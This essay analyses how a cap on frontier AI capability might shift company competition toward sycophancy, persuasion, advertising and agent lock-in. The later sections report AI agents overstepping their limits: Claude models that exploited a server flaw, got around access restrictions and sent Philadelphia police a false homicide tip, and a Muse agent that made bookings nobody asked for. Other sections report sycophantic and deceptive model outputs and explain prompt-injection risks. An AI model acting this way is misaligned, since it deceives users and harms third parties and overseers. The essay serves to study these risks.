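In a larger trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight Llama model to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). One version might claim feelings and show interest in the user's life, while another stayed formal. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,500 had only one conversation.

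In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the formal ones. A short A/B test would therefore exaggerate how much users value warmth. Attachment grew over the same period, and people with the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship.

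The trial found no effect of warmth on emotional or social health. Warmer versions lifted people's mood during a conversation, but by less as the weeks went on, and users did not find them more helpful. Giving the model access to earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Political conversations may have improved emotional health, since people who discussed personal matters did about as well as those who had only one conversation.

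A vulnerable minority can be missed in averages. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a formal one. The trial lasted only a month and included careful safeguards, so it provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

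The best evidence on sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The 11 models it tested approved of users' actions 49% more often than people giving advice did. They also sided with the user in 51% of disputes in which the Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

They ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight exchanges, those who used the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed these judgements.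 Making a chatbot sound less friendly would therefore not fix the problem if it still agreed with everything.

In the 2025 preprint of this work, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. The preprint also shows that the comparison model in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the measured difference may therefore come from people's reactions to harsh criticism, and a balanced adviser might have lost fewer users. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

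In a newer, longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic model over several weeks. They felt good each time, but did not become more intellectually humble or closer to the people in their lives.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. The links were weak, and nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out of the study. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so people who were already unhappy may have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot.

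Chatbots can also help their users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app, in a randomised trial at several institutions. After six weeks, its users reported more positive emotion than the control group, by a third of a standard deviation. They opened the app on 3.5 days a week, although the study required only two. People can evidently return often to a product that does them good, so a rule against frequent use would prevent some benefits along with the harm.

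### When extra use pays

A subscriber on a flat fee costs the company more by chatting more, but the company still gains if the extra use makes people less likely to cancel. This matters to OpenAI, for which losing subscribers remained a challenge in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

Suppose a subscriber costs $5 a month to serve and 10% of subscribers cancel each month, so the average subscriber stays for 10 months. Now suppose a more engaging AI personality increases use by half, raising the monthly cost to $7.50, but also cuts monthly cancellations to 8%. The average stay then rises to 12.5 months.

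| Situation | Profit per subscriber, plain version | Profit per subscriber, engaging version |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $20 a month | $150 | $156 |
| Price of $8 a month | $30 | $6 |
| Price of $8, with three-quarters of the serving cost already committed | $68 | $77 |

The engaging version is slightly more profitable at $20. After a price war it is much less profitable, because each month's margin is too small to cover the extra chatting. In the last row, the company is assumed to have idle chips it must pay for anyway, so only a quarter of the serving cost depends on use, and the engaging version is again more profitable. The profits in that row leave out the committed cost, which is the same for both versions. A cap could therefore push companies toward either version, depending on whether prices fall further than the cost of extra use.

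Free users earn a company money only if they later subscribe or see advertisements. Employers pay for finished work and don't want to buy longer conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth does not make a model seem more helpful, which suggests that a company selling coding tools would gain little from making its model warmer. Flattery could still do harm at work if a model approved bad code or a weak plan.

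### Reputation, lawsuits and companion rules

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days because of public ridicule. Four months later, public anger led the company to bring back GPT-4o. Reputational pressure discourages flattery that users notice and dislike, but it can encourage flattery that they enjoy.

Lawsuits put more pressure on companies to prevent the worst outcomes. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died. OpenAI has since added break reminders, alerts for parents and better detection of distress. Psychiatrists who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found it better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Lesser harms are much less likely to reach court, such as when someone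 doesn't apologise to a friend because a chatbot took their side.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires companies to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California requires similar reminders, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are children. It also lets people sue over violations that injure them. Neither law stops a company from training a model on users' approval or choosing the version that brings the most people back. An early draft of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision.

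### How a cap would change the incentive

Companies compete for users' attachment even without a cap. OpenAI released its most sycophantic update while companies were still racing to build more capable models. A cap would probably make this competition somewhat stronger among consumer chatbots. If every model were about as capable, personality would be one of the few differences users noticed, and a company could improve it through post-training, which takes little computing power. The change should be small for business tools.

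Companies can win users by making their models warmer, but only up to a point. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell when the model became too intimate. The typical model of 2025 was already more than halfway to that peak. Companies could still look for other ways to bring people back, including ones the trial didn't test.

A cap would also remove one excuse for keeping a sycophantic model. In April 2025 OpenAI restored the March version partly because it was better at maths, science and coding. If older and newer versions were equally capable, a company could go back to a less sycophantic one without losing capability. Companies would also release fewer capability upgrades, so they would have more time to test a new personality for a month instead of a few days. Users in the trial grew to like the formal versions over four weeks,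 so longer tests could make a plainer chatbot look like a better product.

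## Competing on persuasion and advertising

Persuasion changes what people believe, buy or do, and one conversation can be enough. It differs from holding people's attention, which a chatbot can do without changing their minds. An AI company can sell persuasion by steering users towards advertisers' products, or by renting its models to businesses and campaigns that want to persuade people.

The evidence suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends at least as much on how a company trains and instructs it as on its general capability. Many caps on general capability would not restrict that training and instruction, so companies could still make their models more persuasive.

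### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest test of AI persuasion so far, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were at the frontier in early 2025. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect, measured as the gap between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, averaged about 9 points.

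| What the researchers changed or compared | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with AI companies' finished models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

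The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size and differed only in their post-training. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 1.6 points, a company would need more than 150 times as much compute to gain the 3.5 points that separated them. Larger models may gain even less than this estimate implies, because among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

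To post-train for persuasion directly, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The method helped the companies' finished models less, perhaps because the replies they wrote at each turn were too alike. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations hardly helped.

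Persuasive models made more checkable claims, and more of those claims were wrong. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to make things up lowered its accuracy without making it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining every method would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate.

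### Which caps would limit persuasion

A ceiling on training compute would do little to limit persuasion, because choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies takes only a small training run and a lot of inference, which a company could easily run on idle chips. A ceiling based on tests of maths, science and programming would miss a change that made a model more persuasive but no better at those subjects. Approval before release could catch such a change if regulators tested persuasion and repeated the test after each update. Even then, a business customer could make the model more persuasive by instructing it to use facts and evidence.

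Under a cap, models would still write faster than people, which is another advantage in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap. It disappeared only when the AI had to write at human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

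Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give two reasons for doubt. First, telling models to use facts did not make them more persuasive overall in experiments with 19,145 people. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Second, they credit general capability for making recent models more persuasive than campaign adverts. If so, a cap would limit persuasion after all. But Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models they tested in late 2025, even though they cite its exam results as a sign of the new models' ability. Those models also differed in post-training, so the comparison isolates capability less well than the 2025 experiments did.

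### How long it lasts, and how often it happens

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of it remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. AI had also raised the average gift to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. A company that wanted to change opinions permanently would probably have to keep persuading people.

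Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views during ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for various tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began looking for natural chances to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

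Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, that amounts to a shift of 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, compared with 21 points.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. People who did encounter it were not much more persuaded, perhaps because the chatbot used a median of only 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

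Some users noticed, and the group rated the chatbot as more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the study paid them for at least ten conversations a week.

This is good evidence that a company could not easily change political opinions in secret just by rewriting a chatbot's instructions. The researchers did not post-train the model to persuade, so a company that did might have more success. The result is also less reassuring about advertising, because people often ask chatbots what to buy, which gives the chatbots an opportunity to promote products.

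### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to beat competitors. Two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products from Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose one from each pair. El and Zou then trained each model on the more popular pitches and, in a second method, also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements for real candidates, judged by simulated voters, and social media posts about news stories, judged by simulated users.

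The table gives the results of the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference.

| Setting and model | Wins against untrained version | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
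| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often in the posts.

The paper's abstract reports the increases as percentages of small numbers, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's posts, which makes them sound larger. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

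Simulated customers cannot discover that a product differs from its description, return it or warn their friends. Training on them therefore rewards false claims more than a market with repeat buyers would. One model also simulated all 20 customers, so they may have shared its biases. El and Zou checked one sales result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons, about the same rate as the simulated customers. They did not check the election or social media results with people.

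### Adverts in AI assistants

Google shows adverts in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, and extended them to desktop computers in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). It now also shows them in AI Mode, its conversational search, according to Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026). OpenAI launched adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

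ChatGPT shows adverts only to people on its free plan and its cheap Go plan, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. Anthropic announced in February that Claude would stay free of adverts.

ChatGPT's adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this is at most about $1 a year per user, and OpenAI has plenty of reason to seek more advertising revenue.

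To choose an advert in ChatGPT, a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation, then runs an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). OpenAI promised before the launch that adverts would be labelled, kept separate from answers and have no influence on them. It has since looked for new places to put adverts, and in October it was testing ones that appear while ChatGPT processes a request (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

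OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an advert talk to an agent that a business sponsors (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). This could make adverts much more effective, since conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than written messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. OpenAI has also expanded its tools for measuring what adverts achieve, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). A company that can measure sales can also train a model to increase them, much as El and Zou did with simulated customers.

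### Do people notice sponsored recommendations?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect of putting adverts inside a chatbot's answers. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book, using either ordinary search or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

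| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy at spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search put them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them but hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books each reader named as promoted were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias count as zero.

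When a chatbot argued for sponsored books, the number of people who chose one more than doubled, whereas moving those books to the top of its list made little difference. Labels and a warning did not significantly reduce the effect of the arguments. OpenAI's promise to keep adverts from influencing answers therefore protects users much more than its promise to label adverts. Hiding the intent to promote the books made the chatbot less persuasive, so a company that wants to avoid detection has to give up some sales.

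Readers who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. Once they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the rest, whereas real advertisers may pay to promote something worse or more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test by Wu and colleagues in which 23 models were gently instructed to favour a sponsor, and most recommended a flight that cost about twice as much. The paper also found that asking for the options in a table was a simple defence that worked on 12 models.

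### Would capped companies turn to persuasion?

Even without a cap, OpenAI introduced adverts while it was still racing to build better models. During its code red in December 2025, it put off work on advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Under a cap there would be fewer improvements to make, so it would have less reason to delay advertising.

The temptation also depends on how much a company loses when users leave. Suppose each user makes ten purchases a year with a chatbot's help, and advertisers pay $2 whenever someone picks a sponsored product. At the rates Salvi and colleagues found, the company earns $5.36 per user a year if the chatbot lists sponsored products first and $12.24 if it argues for them. If the company also makes $100 a year from each user in other ways, arguing for the products is more profitable only if it drives away fewer than 6% of users. If a price war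 cuts that $100 to $10, arguing for them is more profitable as long as fewer than 31% leave.

A cap would probably reduce those other profits, which would make persuasion more attractive. It would also give users more equally good chatbots to switch to, so a company would lose more users if they noticed the persuasion. Users do seem to care, since more than a third of the comments in a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) raised trust and objectivity. But when a chatbot argued for sponsored books without telling readers it was doing so, fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias. More people might notice after months of use, or after a news story, than did during a single purchase.

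The law deters some of this. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou argue that a false claim like the one about silicone could violate it. Section 5 is harder to use against a chatbot that says only true things about a sponsor's product but doesn't mention better products. Rules that only require a label would probably change few purchases.

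A cap could also prevent some persuasion, because without it companies could build stronger models and post-train those to persuade as well. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a hundredfold increase in compute would add 3.2 points to a model's persuasive effect, slightly less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. A cap would make AI more persuasive overall only if it led companies to do enough extra post-training to outweigh the persuasiveness lost by not building stronger models.

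That seems plausible for advertising, where companies can measure sales and users ask for recommendations, but less likely for politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting came up in only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. A company also gains little by changing its users' political views unless a campaign pays it to or it has a large stake in the policy itself, such as whether to lift the cap.

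## Competing to run users' tasks and workflows

An agent can book a flight that a chatbot would only recommend, provided the user has connected an email account and a way to pay. After ten trips, the agent also has a record of which seat the user likes and which hotels the employer will pay for. A rival's equally capable agent would have to gather this information again, so under a cap the record would be one of the few advantages that rivals could not quickly copy.

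Suppose a customer has spent 10 hours connecting her accounts to an agent and correcting its mistakes, and she values her time at $30 an hour. Repeating that work with a rival would cost her $300, or $12.50 a month if she expects to use the new agent for two years. Each agent costs $5 a month to serve. If switching were free, competition between equally capable agents would push the price down to about $5 a month. With the switching cost, her current provider can charge up to $17.50 a month before she would gain by leaving.

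Over two years, the higher price brings in an extra $300, so each company would be willing to spend up to $300 to sign her up first. Switching costs therefore shift price competition to the moment when customers choose their first agent. This gives companies a reason to give agents away early, and perhaps to release them before they are reliable.

### Five sources of switching costs

Narayanan and Kapur expect the price of inference to fall close to its marginal cost, and think AI companies will seek their profits in products built on top of the models. They describe five methods that business software makers have used to keep gross margins at 75% or more for decades, and that AI companies could adapt.

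| Source | In use already | Mostly predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Stored memories, documents and custom instructions | Agents that connect all of a customer's software, or work like staff |
| Ecosystem | App stores and plugins, with little success | Models that improve by training on customers' data |
| Contracts | Multi-year deals, spending commitments, prepaid credits, bundling | Lasting power to keep large customers |
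| Habit | Skill with one company's product, attachment to a model's personality | Workers who can no longer do the job unaided |
| Pricing | A few experiments | Charging for results instead of tokens |

Embedding is the source closest to the example above. OpenAI's Company Knowledge and Anthropic's Claude Cowork are early attempts at it. However, much of the data that would tie a business to an agent is in established systems such as Salesforce and SAP. AI companies mostly can't reach those systems, but they could try to control the agents that link them.

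In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur consider perhaps the first major product to work like a member of staff. An agent on every team would pick up unwritten knowledge. If the customer could not move that knowledge elsewhere, the agent would become an employee that "effectively cannot be fired". For that reason, Narayanan and Kapur expect businesses to resist the idea of such an agent more than any other.

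AI companies' ecosystems are weak so far. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots failed, and Claude's plugins give customers little reason to stay. Businesses have also been reluctant to let AI companies train on their data, though one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start.

Bundling already works, mainly for Microsoft and Google, which can add an assistant to office software that a business already pays for. The assistant then seems free, which makes it hard for OpenAI or Anthropic to compete on price. Kshirsagar sees alliances between cloud companies and AI developers, such as Amazon's with Anthropic, as the main route to lock-in.

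Charging for results would let an AI company collect more from customers who find it hard to leave, though it would not keep customers from leaving. It also encourages both sides to cheat. If a business pays a fee for each customer complaint an agent resolves, the business can combine several problems into one complaint, and the AI company can close complaints without fixing anything.

### What makes leaving easier

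Narayanan and Kapur's case for lock-in is mostly a forecast, since they also say that switching between models costs almost nothing today. Routing tools let a business's software send the same request to any company's model. They help a business that buys only inference, but they would not transfer two years of an agent's memories.

Open standards also let businesses reuse some of the surrounding work with different agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI systems to outside data and tools. A business that builds an MCP connection to its database can use it with agents from competing AI companies. OpenAI's workplace agents can use such custom connections, according to its *Workspace agents security overview*. If standards like this make agents easy to replace, more of the profit may go to customers and to the firms that install agents for them.

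Large buyers can also insist on portability before they sign a contract, but consumers have no one to negotiate this for them. Users of Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories", according to help pages quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). That makes it hard for users to take those memories to a rival. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT from sharing memories with the agent, but the agent keeps the ones it already has.

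OpenAI gives users more control over financial information. They can view and delete the "financial memories" that ChatGPT saves, and the company deletes synced account data within 30 days after they disconnect an account, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT*. If the customer in the example could export her agent's memories and needed only 2 hours to set up a new agent, her provider could charge her an extra $2.50 a month instead of $12.50. But an exported file of everything an agent knows about someone would be very useful to a thief.

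### Dots, Muse and workplace agents

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and it topped the App Store rankings within 10 days (PYMNTS, *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October 21 (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Muse can send emails and make payments through other apps (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails*, 2026). Before the launch, Gangwar reported that it would also track spending in users' bank accounts (*Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar*, 2026).

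OpenAI introduced Dots three weeks after Meta Muse, at first only for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots are agents that look for work without waiting for a request. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks whether the shop matches lower prices and starts a refund request once the user approves. The startup Instinct sells a similar agent.

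OpenAI says the same agents can do office work, including scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems (CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). It has switched them on by default for its Enterprise customers, at no extra charge until January 13. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) suggests the company hopes businesses will get hooked. OpenAI also plans to give each agent its own email address and let it take notes in meetings.

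Meta and OpenAI both require approval for some of the riskiest actions. Muse needs separate approval for every purchase, even when the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). OpenAI says that Dots ask before making a payment or booking, and that users must change passwords and transfer money themselves. With approval, an agent can sign in to a website using a saved password and stay signed in until the session expires, so one approval can cover many later visits.

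Users can reduce how often ChatGPT interrupts them for approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking before every action to approving low-risk actions automatically. OpenAI's workplace agents need a person's approval before they change anything, but the employee who sets up an agent can relax that rule. These agents may have access to files, connected apps, memory and the messages in a Slack channel.

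Approval rules have gaps. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports that Meta employees told the company its Muse agent had done things they hadn't asked for, including making a booking. A rule requiring approval for purchases may not stop a booking that requires no payment, and it can't stop an agent from reading private information.

### What each new permission adds

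An agent can do damage by making a mistake or by following an attacker's instructions. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one stream of words, so it may follow the attacker's instructions.

Consider one agent whose user gives it more access a step at a time.

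| New permission | What it adds for the user | What a mistake could do | What hidden instructions could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Summaries and reminders | Miss an urgent message | Put false information in a summary |
| Send email | Replies to routine messages | Send a private message to the wrong person | Forward private messages to the attacker |
| Open and edit files | Finds and updates documents | Overwrite the only copy of a contract | Steal the contract |
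| Make payments | Pays bills and shops | Pay a bill twice | Pay a fake invoice |

An agent's permissions are more dangerous in combination. If an agent can read email but has no way to send anything out, an attacker can mislead its user but can't steal the messages. Once the agent can also send email, everything it can read is at risk, including any files the user connects later. Email access can also expose the user's other accounts, because many websites send password-reset links by email.

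OpenAI says its defences "help reduce the risk" of hidden instructions but "do not eliminate it". The warning doesn't include a success rate for attacks, but even a low rate matters when an agent reads a lot. If an agent reads 200 emails, pages and documents a day, one in 10,000 contains an attack, and 1% of attacks work, the user has about a 7% chance of a successful attack each year. Among 10 million users, there would be about 2,000 successful attacks every day.

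A defence ten times as good would cut successful attacks from 2,000 to 200 a day, but if agents then read ten times as much, the number would return to 2,000. The damage from each attack depends on the agent's permissions. If an attack costs $50 when the agent has only email and $1,000 when it can also make payments, the expected loss per user rises from about $4 a year to $73, even though the model is no more capable. More valuable access would probably also attract more attackers, raising the loss further.

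Companies limit the damage in several ways. When a user approves a login through the password manager 1Password, OpenAI's model never sees the password. Each of OpenAI's personal agents works on its own computer, and a separate check takes place before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). In June, OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode to protect the small number of users who might need it against prompt injection (Bonifacic, *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*, 2026).

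Competition could weaken some of these protections. Users notice every interruption, but in this example the average user would suffer a successful attack only about once in 14 years, so an agent that asks less often will seem better to most people who try it. The company sees all 2,000 attacks a day, so it knows much more about the danger, and it could face lawsuits or bad publicity. In the first two months of competition between Muse and Dots, both companies kept requiring users to approve purchases, which is some evidence against a rapid race to remove safeguards.

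### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

Agents can also cause trouble on websites whose owners never agreed to deal with them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reports that Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. They also used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

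In the best-known case, on July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page, about an unsolved killing, had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website contained no description of the killer.

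Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)). The model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, which went to a spam folder (Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026)). Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, more than eleven weeks later (CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

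The model did this without being attacked, because its instructions had failed to forbid it. A victim's family and the detectives on the case might have suffered. A user's approval settings give outsiders like these no say in what the model does.

A cap on frontier capability would not have prevented the false tip, because Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025, well below the frontier by July 2026. A cap might do more to prevent cases that take technical skill, such as exploiting a server. Stronger models can also find methods their users did not expect. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking a coding agent running on Claude Fable 5 to find the cause of a stray scrollbar. When he came back, it was opening browser windows on his computer, which he had not told it to do. That did no harm, but an equally inventive agent with access to a company's payment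 system might do some.

Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs in which they occurred. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring works reliably, and says the new tools blocked every case it described. A company selling an agent that shops and books travel could not switch off internet access without withdrawing the product.

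### Would a cap slow the spread of agents?

A cap would slow the adoption of agents if greater capability makes access to users' accounts more valuable, and could speed it up if access can substitute for capability. The effect depends largely on how reliable agents already are.

Suppose an agent saves its user $5 on each task it completes, while a failure costs $200. Checking the agent's work takes $1 of the user's time and catches 90% of failures. The table shows the average gain or loss per task.

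| Agent's success rate | Agent acts alone | User checks each task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −$15.50 | $1.50 |
| 99% | $2.95 | $3.75 |
| 99.9% | $4.80 | $3.98 |

If a cap held agents at 90% reliability, users would gain little from them even by checking everything, and few would connect their accounts. At 99%, agents would be useful, but people should still check their work. Letting an agent act alone would be worthwhile only at 99.9%. Up to that point, capability and access to users' accounts each make the other more valuable.

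A company can also make failures cheaper without improving the model. If refunds, an undo button and spending limits reduce the cost of a failure from $200 to $50, an agent with a 99% success rate is worth $4.45 a task acting alone and $3.90 with checks. Users would then be better off not checking, even though the agent would make as many mistakes as before. The $50 includes only users' own losses, so they would ignore any harm to other people.

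Some evidence suggests that capability has driven adoption. When OpenAI let users connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT, it said that improvements in its GPT-5.5 model supported the feature, according to The Record. More than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgeting, investing and other financial matters, so demand predated the feature. Ortiz had rarely found an agent helpful until she tried one of OpenAI's, which began sending her useful observations as soon as she set it up. The complaints from Meta's staff also suggest that errors could limit people's trust in agents.

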